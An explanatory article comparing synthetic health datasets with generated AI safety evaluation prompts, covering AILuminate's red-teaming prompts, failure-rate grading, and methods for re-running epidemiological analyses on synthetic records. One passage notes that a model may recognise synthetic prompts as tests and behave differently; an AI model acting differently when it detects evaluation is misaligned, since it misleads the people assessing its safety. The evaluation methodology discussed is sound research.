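# Do synthetic evaluation sets lead to the same conclusions about model safety? A test borrowed from synthetic health data

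## What synthetic data and safety evaluations are

Synthetic data are artificial records or texts that stand in for real ones. They come from a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling real ones. Health agencies publish synthetic patient records so that researchers can work without seeing anyone's medical history. People who test AI systems use prompts written by a language model to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers or has dangerous knowledge. In both fields, synthetic data might lead to different conclusions than real data would. Health researchers can check this by repeating a published analysis on the synthetic records and seeing whether its findings still hold. In principle, evaluators could check generated test prompts the same way.

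### Why health bodies release synthetic records

Patient records are confidential, and the rules that protect them slow research. Gonzales, Guruswamy and Smith (2023), in *Synthetic data in health care*, list what a researcher may need before seeing a dataset: a data use agreement, a full study protocol, ethics approval and sometimes a fee. Mumme, Walsh and colleagues, in *Children of the 90s and Synthetic Health Data*, describe getting access to National Health Service (NHS) records in Britain as a series of stages that can each take several months. Some projects run out of time or money during the process. Requests can also fail, and *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* reports that researchers who sought data for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, obtained it in anywhere from 0% to 58% of attempts.

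Synthetic records avoid part of this problem. Gonzales and colleagues report that most of the literature follows the US Census Bureau's definition, in which a statistician fits a model to the original records and then uses the model to generate new values with the same statistical properties. A fully synthetic dataset has no rows belonging to real people, while a partially synthetic one keeps real rows and replaces only the sensitive values.

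Agencies produce synthetic health data for different purposes, so users can tell very little from the word "synthetic" about which conclusions a dataset can support. In England, outside researchers write and debug their code on Simulacrum, a public synthetic version of the national cancer data, and analysts with clearance then run the finished code on the real records. Kafatos, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research*, found that projects run this way took 2.3 months on average from the start of coding to the final release of results. The Czech national registries opened a similar service in May 2025, and by late July 2026 it had delivered data for 173 of 199 requests. Komenda, Klimeš and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, state that the Czech synthetic records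 are for writing and testing code and are not a statistical substitute for the real ones. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies British general-practice records for research, has a much more ambitious aim. CPRD's *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* offers data that researchers can use instead of real records for complex statistical analyses.

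### Marginal and joint distributions

Much depends on which patterns the generator keeps. A marginal distribution gives how often each value of one feature occurs, ignoring all other features. A joint distribution gives how often each combination of values occurs. Take 1,000 imaginary patients, sorted by age and by whether they have a cancer diagnosis:

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
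| Under 65 | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| 65 and over | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The totals along the right and bottom edges are the marginal distributions of age and diagnosis. The four inner cells are the joint distribution.

Now suppose a generator draws each patient's age and diagnosis separately, using the correct totals. Sixty percent of its patients are under 65 and 10% have cancer, so out of 1,000 patients, about 60 (0.6 × 0.1 × 1,000) are under 65 with cancer and about 40 are older with cancer. The totals match the original data, but the cancer rate is now 10% in both age groups, when it was 1.7% among patients under 65 and 22.5% among older patients. A researcher using the synthetic data would get the right number of cancer patients but would wrongly conclude that cancer does not become more common with age.

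Agencies publish data like this. NHS Digital's *artificial data generator* fills in hospital records field by field and deliberately leaves out the dependencies between fields, because those could help someone re-identify a patient. When Mumme and colleagues examined the NHS's artificial hospital data, they found practically no association between diagnosis and treatment. In *Construction of the UKB Synthetic Dataset*, Allen, Callen and colleagues (2021) warn that a simulated "female" participant in their synthetic version of UK Biobank, a large British health study, may have prostate cancer. They built the dataset so that cloud-computing firms could test their systems, and many of its columns do not follow the real frequencies either. Raab, McCall and Cavin state in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* that when data are drawn column by column from exact marginals, tables of a single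 variable will resemble the original, but users should not expect any other table or regression result to do so.

### Fidelity and utility

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data resemble the real data. Utility is whether analyses give similar results on both. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, between "broad" measures, most of which compare the joint distributions without regard to any particular use, and "narrow" measures, which concern a specific analysis. Usage varies, and some researchers reserve "utility" for how well the data work for training a machine-learning model.

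*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) shows that synthetic data can perform well overall and poorly within subgroups. Kuo and colleagues trained four kinds of generative model on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults whose underlying structure they knew exactly. All four reproduced the marginal distributions. They then fitted a standard model of cardiovascular risk to each synthetic dataset and compared its predictions with what happened in the original cohort, using a score on which 0 means that predicted risks rise in step with observed ones. Over the whole cohort, one generator's data scored 0.048, slightly better than the original data's 0.065. Within five groups defined by level of social disadvantage, the same synthetic data scored between 0.15 and 0.35, against 0.04 to 0.08 for the original. Someone who checked only the overall score would have approved this dataset,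 even though it did worse than the original in all five groups.

### A safety evaluation from start to finish

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a convenient example because the paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step. The benchmark starts from 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about safety training and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

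Testers send each prompt to the target model, the AI model under test, and record its response. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response is a failure. In AILuminate, the judge works from a written standard, under which a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable or encourage one. People would judge most accurately but cannot keep up with the volume, so MLCommons uses a group of language models that decide jointly, and human raters check a small share. MLCommons designed this judge to let as few unsafe responses through as possible, which means it also flags many safe ones. In AILuminate's successor, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the judge first scores how far a response legitimises or enables harm, and a separate document sets the point at which those scores amount to a violation.

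The failure rate is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the target model's response unsafe or wrong:

failure rate = failed responses ÷ all responses

A model that fails on 60 of 12,000 prompts has a failure rate of 0.5%. This rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model.

Evaluators draw two kinds of conclusion from failure rates. A ranking finding is that one model fails more often than another. A threshold finding is that a model's failure rate, or its score on a capability test, is above or below a set limit. AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 unsafe responses in 12,000. The four lower grades depend on how a model compares with a reference score, which MLCommons takes from small, openly available models that do well on the test. A model earns Very Good if its failure rate is at most half the reference rate, and Poor if it is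 at least three times the reference rate. If the reference model failed on 120 prompts, a model with 60 failures would get Very Good and one with 61 would get Good.

AILuminate uses red-teaming prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful responses, and the target model passes by refusing or answering safely. Red-teaming in the fuller sense is a live exercise, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as dynamic and interactive, whereas benchmarks are meant to be easy to repeat. Capability questions measure what a model can do. They often have an answer key, and a high score may be the worrying result. For example, CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes biology benchmarks that test whether a model can supply accurate scientific information that might help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

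Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) point out in *SSP-Bench* that, while the answer to a maths problem stays the same however the question is worded, a model's response to a harmful request depends on how it interprets the user's intent. Rephrasing the request or wrapping it in a role-play can change the response even when the aim is the same. A generator of red-teaming prompts therefore has to get the wording and framing right as well as the topic.

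### Why evaluators write prompts with models

Conversations that people already have with chatbots are the obvious source of realistic prompts, but like health records, they are hard to share. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers such as OpenAI, which published their work, can sample their own users' conversations but usually cannot share them with outside evaluators. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to build AILuminate from recorded conversations because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts.

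Writing prompts by hand takes money and organisation. MLCommons needed 24,000, including a practice set for developers, and bought them from three suppliers after reviewing proposals and holding interviews. Ghosh and colleagues describe the prompts as human-created, although suppliers had to declare whether a language model had generated any part of each one. A language model can write prompts in bulk. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with showing that generated adversarial prompts could extend coverage well beyond that of manual red-teaming.

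Published questions also become less useful over time. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model released after a benchmark may have seen its questions during training. Deniz and colleagues add that scores cluster near the top as models improve: on one collection of safety tests the average score was at least 99%, which makes it hard to distinguish between models. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential and holds others in reserve. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme in August 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers have not seen. Another remedy is to generate new questions for each round of testing.

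Synthetic prompts can also cover topics that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so an evaluator who wants a thousand prompts on the subject could wait a long time to collect them from real users. The generator that Deniz and colleagues built bases its safety prompts on documented AI incidents and targets topics and difficulty levels that its pool of prompts still lacks.

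Sheahan and Carroll warn that synthetic prompts, like hand-written ones, can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as tests and behave differently.

### The question in three parts

Evaluators can check the fidelity of a prompt set much as a registry would check synthetic health data. MLCommons compared the lengths of its prompts with those of prompts from real chatbot users, and 15 volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts. The length comparison covers only the marginal distribution of one feature. Neither check shows whether a model would fail as often on these prompts as on real ones.

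To test this, an evaluator needs a reference set of real or human-written prompts whose results the synthetic set should reproduce. The evaluator then checks whether both sets put the models in the same order, give failure rates of the same size, and place each model on the same side of the limit. The two sets can agree on one of these and disagree on another, as some invented failure rates show. Suppose a model passes if its rate is below 5%.

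| Model | Reference set | Synthetic set X | Synthetic set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| B | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| C | 9% | 20% | 8% |

Set X ranks the models correctly, but its rates are two to three times too high. It fails A and B, which should pass, and so would mislead a regulator enforcing the limit. Set Y stays within two percentage points of every true rate and passes or fails every model correctly, but it makes B look safer than A, which would mislead a buyer choosing between them.

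When a synthetic set and a reference set disagree, that alone does not identify the cause. Deniz and colleagues note that the models may really behave differently on unfamiliar prompts, or one of the tests may be poorly constructed.

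## How a published health analysis is re-run on synthetic data

To re-run a published health analysis on synthetic data, researchers first reproduce it on the real data. They then fit a generator to those data, draw synthetic datasets from it, repeat the analysis on each one and score how well the results agree with those from the real data. Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025), in *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, applied these steps to six papers on subjects ranging from blood pressure to loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Parity*, defined the steps formally and applied them to eight social-science papers, several of them about health.

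### Choosing a paper and reproducing it

Researchers can run the test only if they have the real data to compare the synthetic results with. Rosenblatt and colleagues chose papers based on four large American surveys with public data. They wanted recent, peer-reviewed papers from surveys that had each led to at least 100 publications. Kapar and colleagues worked with restricted German and Canadian data and picked papers that would be difficult in different ways. The smallest study had 262 participants and the largest had more than 113,000.

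The researchers then repeat the original analysis on the real data. If they skipped this step and got a different result on the synthetic data, they could not tell whether the generator or their own code was responsible. Rosenblatt and colleagues put at least two people and 30 hours into each paper, and still could not reproduce everything. Many papers did not explain how they prepared the data. One, on obesity and death from cerebrovascular disease (such as stroke), did not say how it identified those deaths. Rosenblatt's team guessed that it counted people who had a history of the disease and had since died, and reproduced 16 of the 18 findings they attempted.

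Findings that fail at this stage drop out of the test. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their benchmark towards analyses that are simple to explain, so a good score on the remaining findings may not carry over to more complicated analyses.

### Writing claims as findings

Next, the researchers turn each claim into a finding, a statement that is either true or false for any given dataset. Some claims only require comparing numbers, such as one paper's report that people who tried marijuana before alcohol or cigarettes were more likely to be Black or Hispanic than White or Asian. Other claims need a cut-off. To test the claim that obesity was not associated with cerebrovascular death, Rosenblatt and colleagues checked whether the correlation between the two lay between -0.05 and 0.05. They counted a correlation as "strong" if it was above 0.7, a common convention.

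For most comparisons they checked only whether the two quantities came out in the same order, not the size of the difference or its statistical significance. If one group's rate is 20 percentage points higher than another's in the real data and one point higher in the synthetic data, the finding still holds by this test.

### Generating the records

Before fitting a generator, researchers decide which variables to include. Kapar and colleagues compared two approaches. In "general" synthesis, they gave the generator all the original variables and calculated derived ones, such as questionnaire scores, from the synthetic records. In "task-specific" synthesis, they calculated the derived variables first and gave the generator only what the analysis needed. For the loneliness paper, this cut 47 variables to nine, and the results came closer to the original. An agency that publishes one dataset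 for many users may not be able to do this, because it does not know which analyses they will run.

A common way to generate the records is sequential synthesis, which produces one variable at a time, each from those before it. Suppose the records contain a patient's age group, cancer diagnosis, treatment and survival. The researchers fit three models to the real data:

1. The first predicts diagnosis from age group.
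2. The second predicts treatment from age group and diagnosis.
3. The third predicts survival from age group, diagnosis and treatment.

To create a synthetic patient, the program draws an age group according to how often each occurs in the real data. It gives the age group to the first model, which returns a probability of cancer, and draws a diagnosis with that probability. It then gives the age group and diagnosis to the second model to get a treatment, and all three values to the third model to get survival. For numerical variables such as blood pressure, El Emam and colleagues smooth the predicted distribution before drawing from it.

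The generator in the earlier cancer example drew age and diagnosis separately and so lost the link between them. Sequential synthesis keeps the link because it draws the diagnosis after the age, using the rate for that age group. In symbols, with a, d, t and s for the four variables:

p(a, d, t, s) = p(a) × p(d given a) × p(t given a, d) × p(s given a, d, t)

This identity holds for any four variables in any order. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2014), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, point out that building the data this way always gives a valid joint distribution. That distribution may still be wrong. For example, if a treatment helps only younger patients and the third model leaves this out, the synthetic records will lack it too.

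Other generators learn all the variables together. CTGAN, which El Emam and colleagues compared with sequential synthesis, trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. Kapar and colleagues used adversarial random forests, which work in a similar way but use decision trees instead of neural networks.

### Drawing many datasets and computing parity

A single synthetic dataset may agree or disagree with the original by luck, because training the generator and drawing records from it both involve chance. Researchers therefore repeat both steps. Kapar and colleagues trained 100 generators on each original dataset and drew 20 synthetic datasets from each generator, which gave 2,000 per original. Rosenblatt and colleagues trained each generator ten times and drew 25 datasets each time. In the earlier *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic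 Data* (2020), Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues began with five synthetic datasets for each of five medical studies. They then repeated the process 1,000 times for three of the studies to see how much the estimates varied.

Rosenblatt and colleagues summarise the results of these draws as epistemic parity, or parity for short:

parity = synthetic datasets on which the finding comes out as it did on the real data ÷ all synthetic datasets

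If a finding is true of the real data and of 200 out of 250 synthetic datasets, its parity is 0.8.

Whether 0.8 is a poor result depends on how secure the original finding was. Some published findings rest on a small difference that might have vanished if the survey had reached slightly different people. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested for this with a Bayesian bootstrap of the real data. For each finding, they gave every real person a random weight, recalculated the result, and repeated this with new weights. All but three of the findings, more than 97%, held every time. The researchers treat the bootstrap score as a ceiling, since synthetic data shouldn't be expected to reproduce a finding more reliably than the real data do.

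### Measuring agreement between estimates

Health papers usually estimate the size of an effect and give a range of uncertainty. El Emam and colleagues use four measures to check whether these match, which parity does not show. Most of the measures come from research on whether studies of health databases agree with randomised trials. *Should we synthesize more than we need* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four.

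In a small Italian study, *Privacy-preserving synthetic data from a national CIDP registry*, Signori, Schirinzi and colleagues (2026) re-ran a published analysis of diet and chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyradiculoneuropathy (CIDP), a rare immune disease of the nerves. The original analysis compared 195 patients with 195 healthy people, chosen from patients' partners and matched by sex. Signori and colleagues used sequential synthesis to generate one synthetic dataset of the same size. They synthesized the data for men and women separately and generated disease status last.

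Their results are odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 for fish means that people who ate fish at least once a week had lower odds of being patients than people who ate it less often. In the real data the ratio was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval (the conventional range of uncertainty) of 0.33 to 0.81. In the synthetic data it was 0.44, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.68. Both ratios come from a model that included fish and rice together.

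**Decision agreement** means that the two estimates have the same direction and the same statistical significance. Both fish estimates are below 1 and neither interval includes 1, so they agree.

**Estimate agreement** means that the synthetic estimate lies inside the real data's confidence interval. The estimates for fish agree, because the synthetic estimate is 0.44 and the interval is 0.33 to 0.81.

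**Standardized difference** asks whether the gap between the estimates is small enough to be put down to chance. El Emam and colleagues describe it in words, and *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, one of the studies that compare databases with trials, gives the formula for that setting. Applied to synthetic data, it is:

Z = (real estimate - synthetic estimate) ÷ √(real variance + synthetic variance)

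The variance is the square of the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty. The estimates agree if Z is between -1.96 and 1.96. The test uses the logarithms of odds ratios because their confidence intervals are symmetrical only on that scale. The logarithms of the two fish ratios are -0.65 and -0.82, and each has a standard error of about 0.23. Z is therefore about 0.5, well within that range.

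**Confidence interval overlap** measures how much of each interval the two have in common:

overlap = ½ × (shared length ÷ real length + shared length ÷ synthetic length)

The overlap is 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that do not meet. On the log scale, the real interval for fish has a length of 0.898, the synthetic one 0.887, and the part they share 0.723. The overlap is the average of 0.723 ÷ 0.898 and 0.723 ÷ 0.887, or about 0.81.

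These measures can be lenient. A synthetic interval centred on the real one scores 0.75 for overlap whether it is twice or half as long, although an interval that is too short gives researchers false confidence. The standardized difference is easier to pass when the estimates are less certain, as they are in small studies. Kapar and colleagues report a number instead of a pass or fail. They divide the gap between the real and synthetic estimates by the real estimate's standard error and average this over all the results in a table.

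### Where the measures disagree

Rice is a harder case than fish. Signori and colleagues compared two groups, people who ate rice once or twice a week and people who ate it three or more times a week, with people who ate it less than once a week. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the published odds ratios and intervals.

| | Fish, at least weekly | Rice, 1–2 times a week | Rice, 3 or more times a week |
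|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds ratio | 0.52 (0.33–0.81) | 0.88 (0.55–1.41) | 0.45 (0.24–0.86) |
| Synthetic odds ratio | 0.44 (0.28–0.68) | 1.12 (0.71–1.77) | 0.43 (0.22–0.84) |
| Same direction? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same significance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of Z | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Interval overlap | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

For people who ate rice once or twice a week, the odds ratio rose from below 1 in the real data to 1.12 in the synthetic data. Decision agreement fails because the direction changed. Estimate agreement holds because 1.12 is inside the real interval, and Z is far below 1.96. The overlap of 0.74 is only a little lower than the 0.81 for fish, so the overlap scores alone would not show that one of the two effects had reversed.

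Parity depends on how the researcher words the finding. "People who ate rice once or twice a week had lower odds of CIDP" is true of the real data but false of the synthetic data. "Eating rice once or twice a week had no significant association with CIDP" is true of both. The second wording is a fairer test of the generator because the real interval runs from 0.55 to 1.41, so the original study could not establish a direction.

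Even if a generator captured the real data perfectly, estimates from its synthetic datasets would vary around the real estimate, with about the same standard error as the real estimate. By a rough calculation, about 30% of those datasets would give an odds ratio above 1 for rice once or twice a week, so the reversal is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the findings that held. A perfect generator would give a significant result in the right direction for fish in about 81% of its datasets, and for frequent rice eating in about 69%. Signori and colleagues generated one dataset, and both findings held. Another dataset from the same generator could easily have failed to reproduce one of them, which is why the larger studies generate hundreds of datasets.

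El Emam and colleagues expect estimate agreement of 83% when there is no bias. That figure is right for two independent samples from the same population, because both estimates vary. But a synthetic dataset comes from a model of the real sample, so only the synthetic estimate varies around the real one. A perfect generator should therefore reach about 95% when each estimate comes from a single synthetic dataset, and one that scores 83% may be adding some error.

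### Choices that favour agreement

Two decisions in the CIDP study made agreement more likely. The first was how Signori and colleagues chose variables for the joint model of fish and rice. They tested each food and habit separately in both datasets and included only those that were significant in both. They deliberately left out any that were significant only in the synthetic data, because such results probably came from the generator and were not new clinical evidence. That is sensible when studying CIDP, but a test of the synthetic data needs to count those associations as errors. The separate tests include them, so they are a better guide than the close match in the joint model to how often the generator created a false association.

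The other decision is how to generate the data. Signori and colleagues generated disease status last, using logistic regression, and then analysed the data with logistic regression. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016) warn in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* that building synthetic data around the model an analyst plans to use may falsely reassure the analyst that the model is correct. Patterns that the model ignores, such as interactions between variables, will also be missing from the synthetic data. For example, if fish protected only people who rarely ate rice, a generator that left out this interaction would produce data in which a model that also left it out looked adequate.

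### Matching the dataset and learning about the population

All of these measures compare synthetic results with one real dataset, but researchers usually want to know about the wider population it came from. A close match does not guarantee a correct answer about that population. If the 390 people in the Italian study happened to be unusual, a faithful synthetic copy would be unusual in the same way.

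El Emam and colleagues tested how closely estimates from synthetic data match both the original sample and the population it came from. They treated each of three large health datasets as a population whose true values they knew, and drew 1,000 samples from each. They then fitted generators to every sample and analysed the synthetic data. Against the population, they measured bias (the average error) and coverage (how often a 95% confidence interval contains the population value). They also measured statistical power, the share of runs in which the analysis detects the effect, and how much the estimates varied from run to run.

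An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about the population has to allow for extra uncertainty. El Emam and colleagues use a rule that Raab, Nowok and Dibben derived. Suppose the real dataset has n records and the analyst has m synthetic datasets of k records each. The combined estimate is the average of the m estimates, and its variance is:

variance = mean variance × (k/n + 1/m)

The mean variance is the average of the variances from analysing each synthetic dataset as if it were real. The 95% confidence interval is the combined estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the new variance.

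The two terms in the brackets stand for two sources of error. The real sample differs from the population by chance, and the synthetic data differ from the real sample by chance. When the synthetic datasets are the same size as the original, k/n is 1 and both errors have about the same variance, V. Averaging over m datasets divides the second error's variance by m, so the total is V + V/m.

With one synthetic dataset, the total variance is 2V. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval should be about 41% wider (a factor of √2) than the one the software computes. With ten datasets, the total variance is 1.1V and the interval is about 5% wider. El Emam and colleagues recommend that data holders release ten datasets and that analysts combine the results. Adding more datasets brings the variance closer to V but never below it, because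 the synthetic data cannot hold more information about the population than the real sample.

Generating more records does not remove this limit. An analyst who draws one synthetic dataset ten times the size of the original will calculate a variance of about V/10 and an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. The rule corrects this by multiplying V/10 by 10 + 1, which gives 1.1V, the same variance as for ten synthetic datasets of the original size.

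The correction, which widens each synthetic interval by √2, changes one of the results on CIDP. The interval for fish goes from 0.28–0.68 to about 0.23–0.82, which is still below 1. The interval for eating rice three or more times a week goes from 0.22–0.84 to about 0.17–1.11, so the association is no longer significant. Signori and colleagues published their synthetic dataset, so other researchers can analyse it without seeing the real records. Anyone working from the synthetic data alone should report the finding on fish and treat the one on rice as uncertain. Signori and colleagues advise researchers to confirm any clinical result with the original records.

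They did not need the correction to compare the synthetic data with the real data. Snoke and colleagues explain that an analyst making this comparison is estimating the result and standard error that the real dataset would give, so the unadjusted variance is the right one to use. Raab and colleagues add that a single synthetic dataset is enough for an analyst who will later run the final analysis on the real records. A single dataset gives a less precise estimate than an average of ten, but the analyst's final results will come from the real records.

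The combining rule also assumes large samples, and 390 people is not many, so the widened intervals for CIDP are approximate. It applies only when all the values under analysis are synthetic and the analyst uses the same method that would suit the real data. Most importantly, it assumes that the generator's model is the one that produced the real data, which Raab and colleagues consider highly unlikely to be exactly true. The rule can widen an interval but cannot correct a biased estimate. For example, ten datasets from the generator that drew age and diagnosis separately would, even when properly combined, give a precise but wrong estimate that cancer is equally common in young and old people.

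## What the health re-runs found

When researchers re-run published health analyses on synthetic data, the direction of a finding usually stays the same, but its size is less reliable. Kapar and colleagues ran the most recent large test, which covered six papers, and report that the synthetic results consistently agreed with the originals. The table gives the average confidence interval overlap (1 is a perfect match) for one analysis from each of five papers. For two papers, Kapar and colleagues also tried generating synthetic data for only the variables that the analysis needed.

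| Topic | Participants | Variables | Overlap, all variables | Overlap, needed variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 98,332 | 7 | 0.82 | |
| Early heart attack | 1,713 | 12 | 0.82 | |
| Children's physical activity | 262 | 28 | 0.79 | |
| Type 1 diabetes | 101,570 | 19 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Loneliness | 113,527 | 47 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

For the sixth paper, on body measurements, Kapar and colleagues compared distributions of abdominal fat thickness. These matched closely, even though 80% of participants had no scan.

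The loneliness paper had the most participants and the worst overlap. Its synthetic estimates were on average 4.2 standard errors away from the real ones, or 2.3 when the generator handled only the variables needed. Sample size explains part of this. With 113,527 adults, the confidence intervals are so narrow that even a small error puts the synthetic estimate outside them. Relative to the variation in the data, the intervals in a study of 262 children are about 20 times wider, which makes high overlap easier to achieve. The smaller study's better overlap therefore doesn't mean that the generator learned more from its data.

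### Rare conditions and small groups

The heart attack study compared 522 people who had a heart attack at 45 or younger with 1,191 controls. Very few of the controls had hypertension, and the generator roughly doubled that number. The odds ratios below are calculated from the counts, without the original paper's adjustments.

| | Real data | Synthetic data (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with hypertension | 131 | 124 |
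| Controls with hypertension | 6 | 13 |
| Total with hypertension | 137 | 137 |
| Odds ratio | 66 | 28 |

The figure of 13 is the median across 2,000 synthetic datasets, so one unlucky draw can't explain this. The generator kept the total number of people with hypertension the same but weakened the link between hypertension and heart attacks. The likely cause is that adversarial random forests divide the records into small cells and draw each variable independently within a cell. If a cell contains both patients and controls, the generator spreads the hypertension across both.

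The link with smoking is diluted in the same way. The number of current smokers fell from 430 to 415 among patients and rose from 287 to 302 among controls. The effect is smaller than for hypertension because 15 extra smokers enlarge a group of 287 by only about 5%, while seven extra people with hypertension more than double a group of six. The synthetic data would still show that hypertension is more common among heart attack patients, but an estimate of how much it raises the odds would be far too low.

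Rare conditions can also disappear from synthetic data. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues, 2026) re-ran a study of bleeding and death among patients taking blood thinners, using 1,727 records with 39 variables. Fewer than five patients in the original data had a record of obesity, and none in the synthetic data did. The synthetic distributions of other conditions were less accurate in the smaller treatment group, which had 493 patients, than in the larger one, which had 1,234.

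The overall results of that study were similar to the original, but its hazard ratios, which compare how quickly deaths or bleeds occur in the two groups, were less certain. Agreement on deaths was a weak test because the original hazard ratio of 1.26 had a confidence interval that included 1. Halilovic and colleagues advise researchers to verify results on the original data whenever possible.

An earlier test at a hospital in Haifa found much the same pattern. In *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, Reiner Benaim and colleagues re-ran five of the hospital's studies. One compared two types of insulin in 4,677 patients. Among patients with low levels of the blood protein albumin, low blood sugar was more common with one type, and all 1,000 synthetic datasets reproduced this result. Results for small groups were less stable. In one analysis of surgical patients, synthetic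 estimates of the share who received a stomach-protecting drug ranged from 10.5 percentage points too low to 8.5 points too high. In another study, on kidney injury after scans, all five synthetic datasets underestimated the odds ratio for people with diabetes, very few of whom had received an MRI scan.

### Many variables or derived variables

Kapar and colleagues recommend generating only the variables that an analysis needs. But when they did this for the loneliness paper, they also changed whether they calculated the questionnaire scores before or after generating the data.

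Pilgram and colleagues separately tested the effect of the number of variables. For each of 12 medical datasets, they started with the variables needed for one analysis and added up to 120 others. They trained seven kinds of generator, including adversarial random forests, on 10,000 records each time. For five of the seven, adding variables had no detectable effect on how closely the synthetic results agreed with the real ones. Agreement improved slightly for one of the other two and worsened slightly for the other.

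For adversarial random forests, the estimated effect on interval overlap was close to zero, and its confidence interval ruled out an average loss of more than about 0.0026 per added variable. At that rate, the 38 variables removed from the loneliness data would account for at most 0.10 of the 0.31 improvement. Pilgram and colleagues used different datasets, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that calculating the scores first accounted for most of the improvement.

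A derived score can go wrong even when every variable behind it looks right. The loneliness study adds up nine answers to measure depression. Suppose that each answer has a variance of 1 and that every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total is the nine variances plus the 72 covariances (each of the nine answers paired with the other eight):

9 + 72 × 0.5 = 45

If the generator reproduces each answer's distribution but weakens the correlations to 0.4, the variance of the total falls to 37.8. Checking each answer separately would not reveal this problem. Kapar and colleagues found that the standard deviations of the depression and anxiety scores were among the results that improved when they calculated the scores first.

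The diabetes study is even more fragile because it identifies type 1 diabetes with a rule that combines five variables and depends partly on which values are missing. An error in any of the five can give a synthetic person the wrong diagnosis. Only 371 of the 101,570 real participants had the disease, and in an analysis of those patients alone, the overlap was 0.44. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers applied the rule before generating the synthetic data and generated the diagnosis directly.

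### Differences between generators

El Emam and colleagues compared sequential synthesis with CTGAN, which uses neural networks, on data from a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish register of colorectal cancer, estimating one odds ratio for each. With sequential synthesis, combining ten synthetic datasets was enough to do well on all eight measures, and some measures stopped improving after five. Results from a single dataset, without the correction for extra uncertainty, were generally poor.

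Even with combined datasets, CTGAN's estimates for the trial and the survey were badly biased, and its analyses often missed the real effect, although it did well on the Danish register. Its confidence intervals for the trial and the survey still had coverage above 95%. This was possible because El Emam and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained the average estimate across all runs, whether or not that average was correct. They note that their version of CTGAN had little tuning and handled missing values less well, so a better implementation might have done better.

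Rosenblatt and colleagues tested six generators that offer differential privacy, a guarantee that the output would be almost the same without any one person's record. These generators add random noise to achieve this. Parity was high for five of the eight papers, including two on which all six generators reproduced every finding on every dataset. The other three papers caused different problems:

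- A study of people who tried marijuana before alcohol or cigarettes had nearly 300,000 records and only six variables. Only two generators did reasonably well.
- A study of high school football and later depression had 1,762 participants and 27 variables with weak links between them. Only one generator did well.
- A study of racial bias in predicted maths scores had 57 variables. Only two generators could process it in the time allowed, but both reproduced every finding.

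No generator was best on all the papers, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about the next.

Every generator failed to reproduce the same three findings. These were the participants' average years of schooling (12.53), the percentages of people with particular disorders, and the percentages of students from richer and poorer families who kept or developed an interest in science careers. All three depend on specific values, whereas most of the other findings only require one quantity to be larger than another. Rosenblatt and colleagues explain that the variables behind these three findings have many possible values, so the generators had to add more noise to them.

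Stronger privacy protection made little difference. Rosenblatt and colleagues varied epsilon, the setting that controls the privacy guarantee, from about 0.05 (strict) to 7.4 (loose). Some generators did worse at the strictest settings, but the loosest settings did not help reproduce the hardest findings. The researchers suspect that a generator's structure matters more than the amount of noise. Parity may also understate the damage, because it mostly ignores the size of a difference.

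### False positives from unbiased data

Synthetic data can be right on average and still produce too many false positives. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues showed this in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) by simulating patients from a population whose true values they knew. They generated one synthetic dataset from each sample and analysed each one as if it were real.

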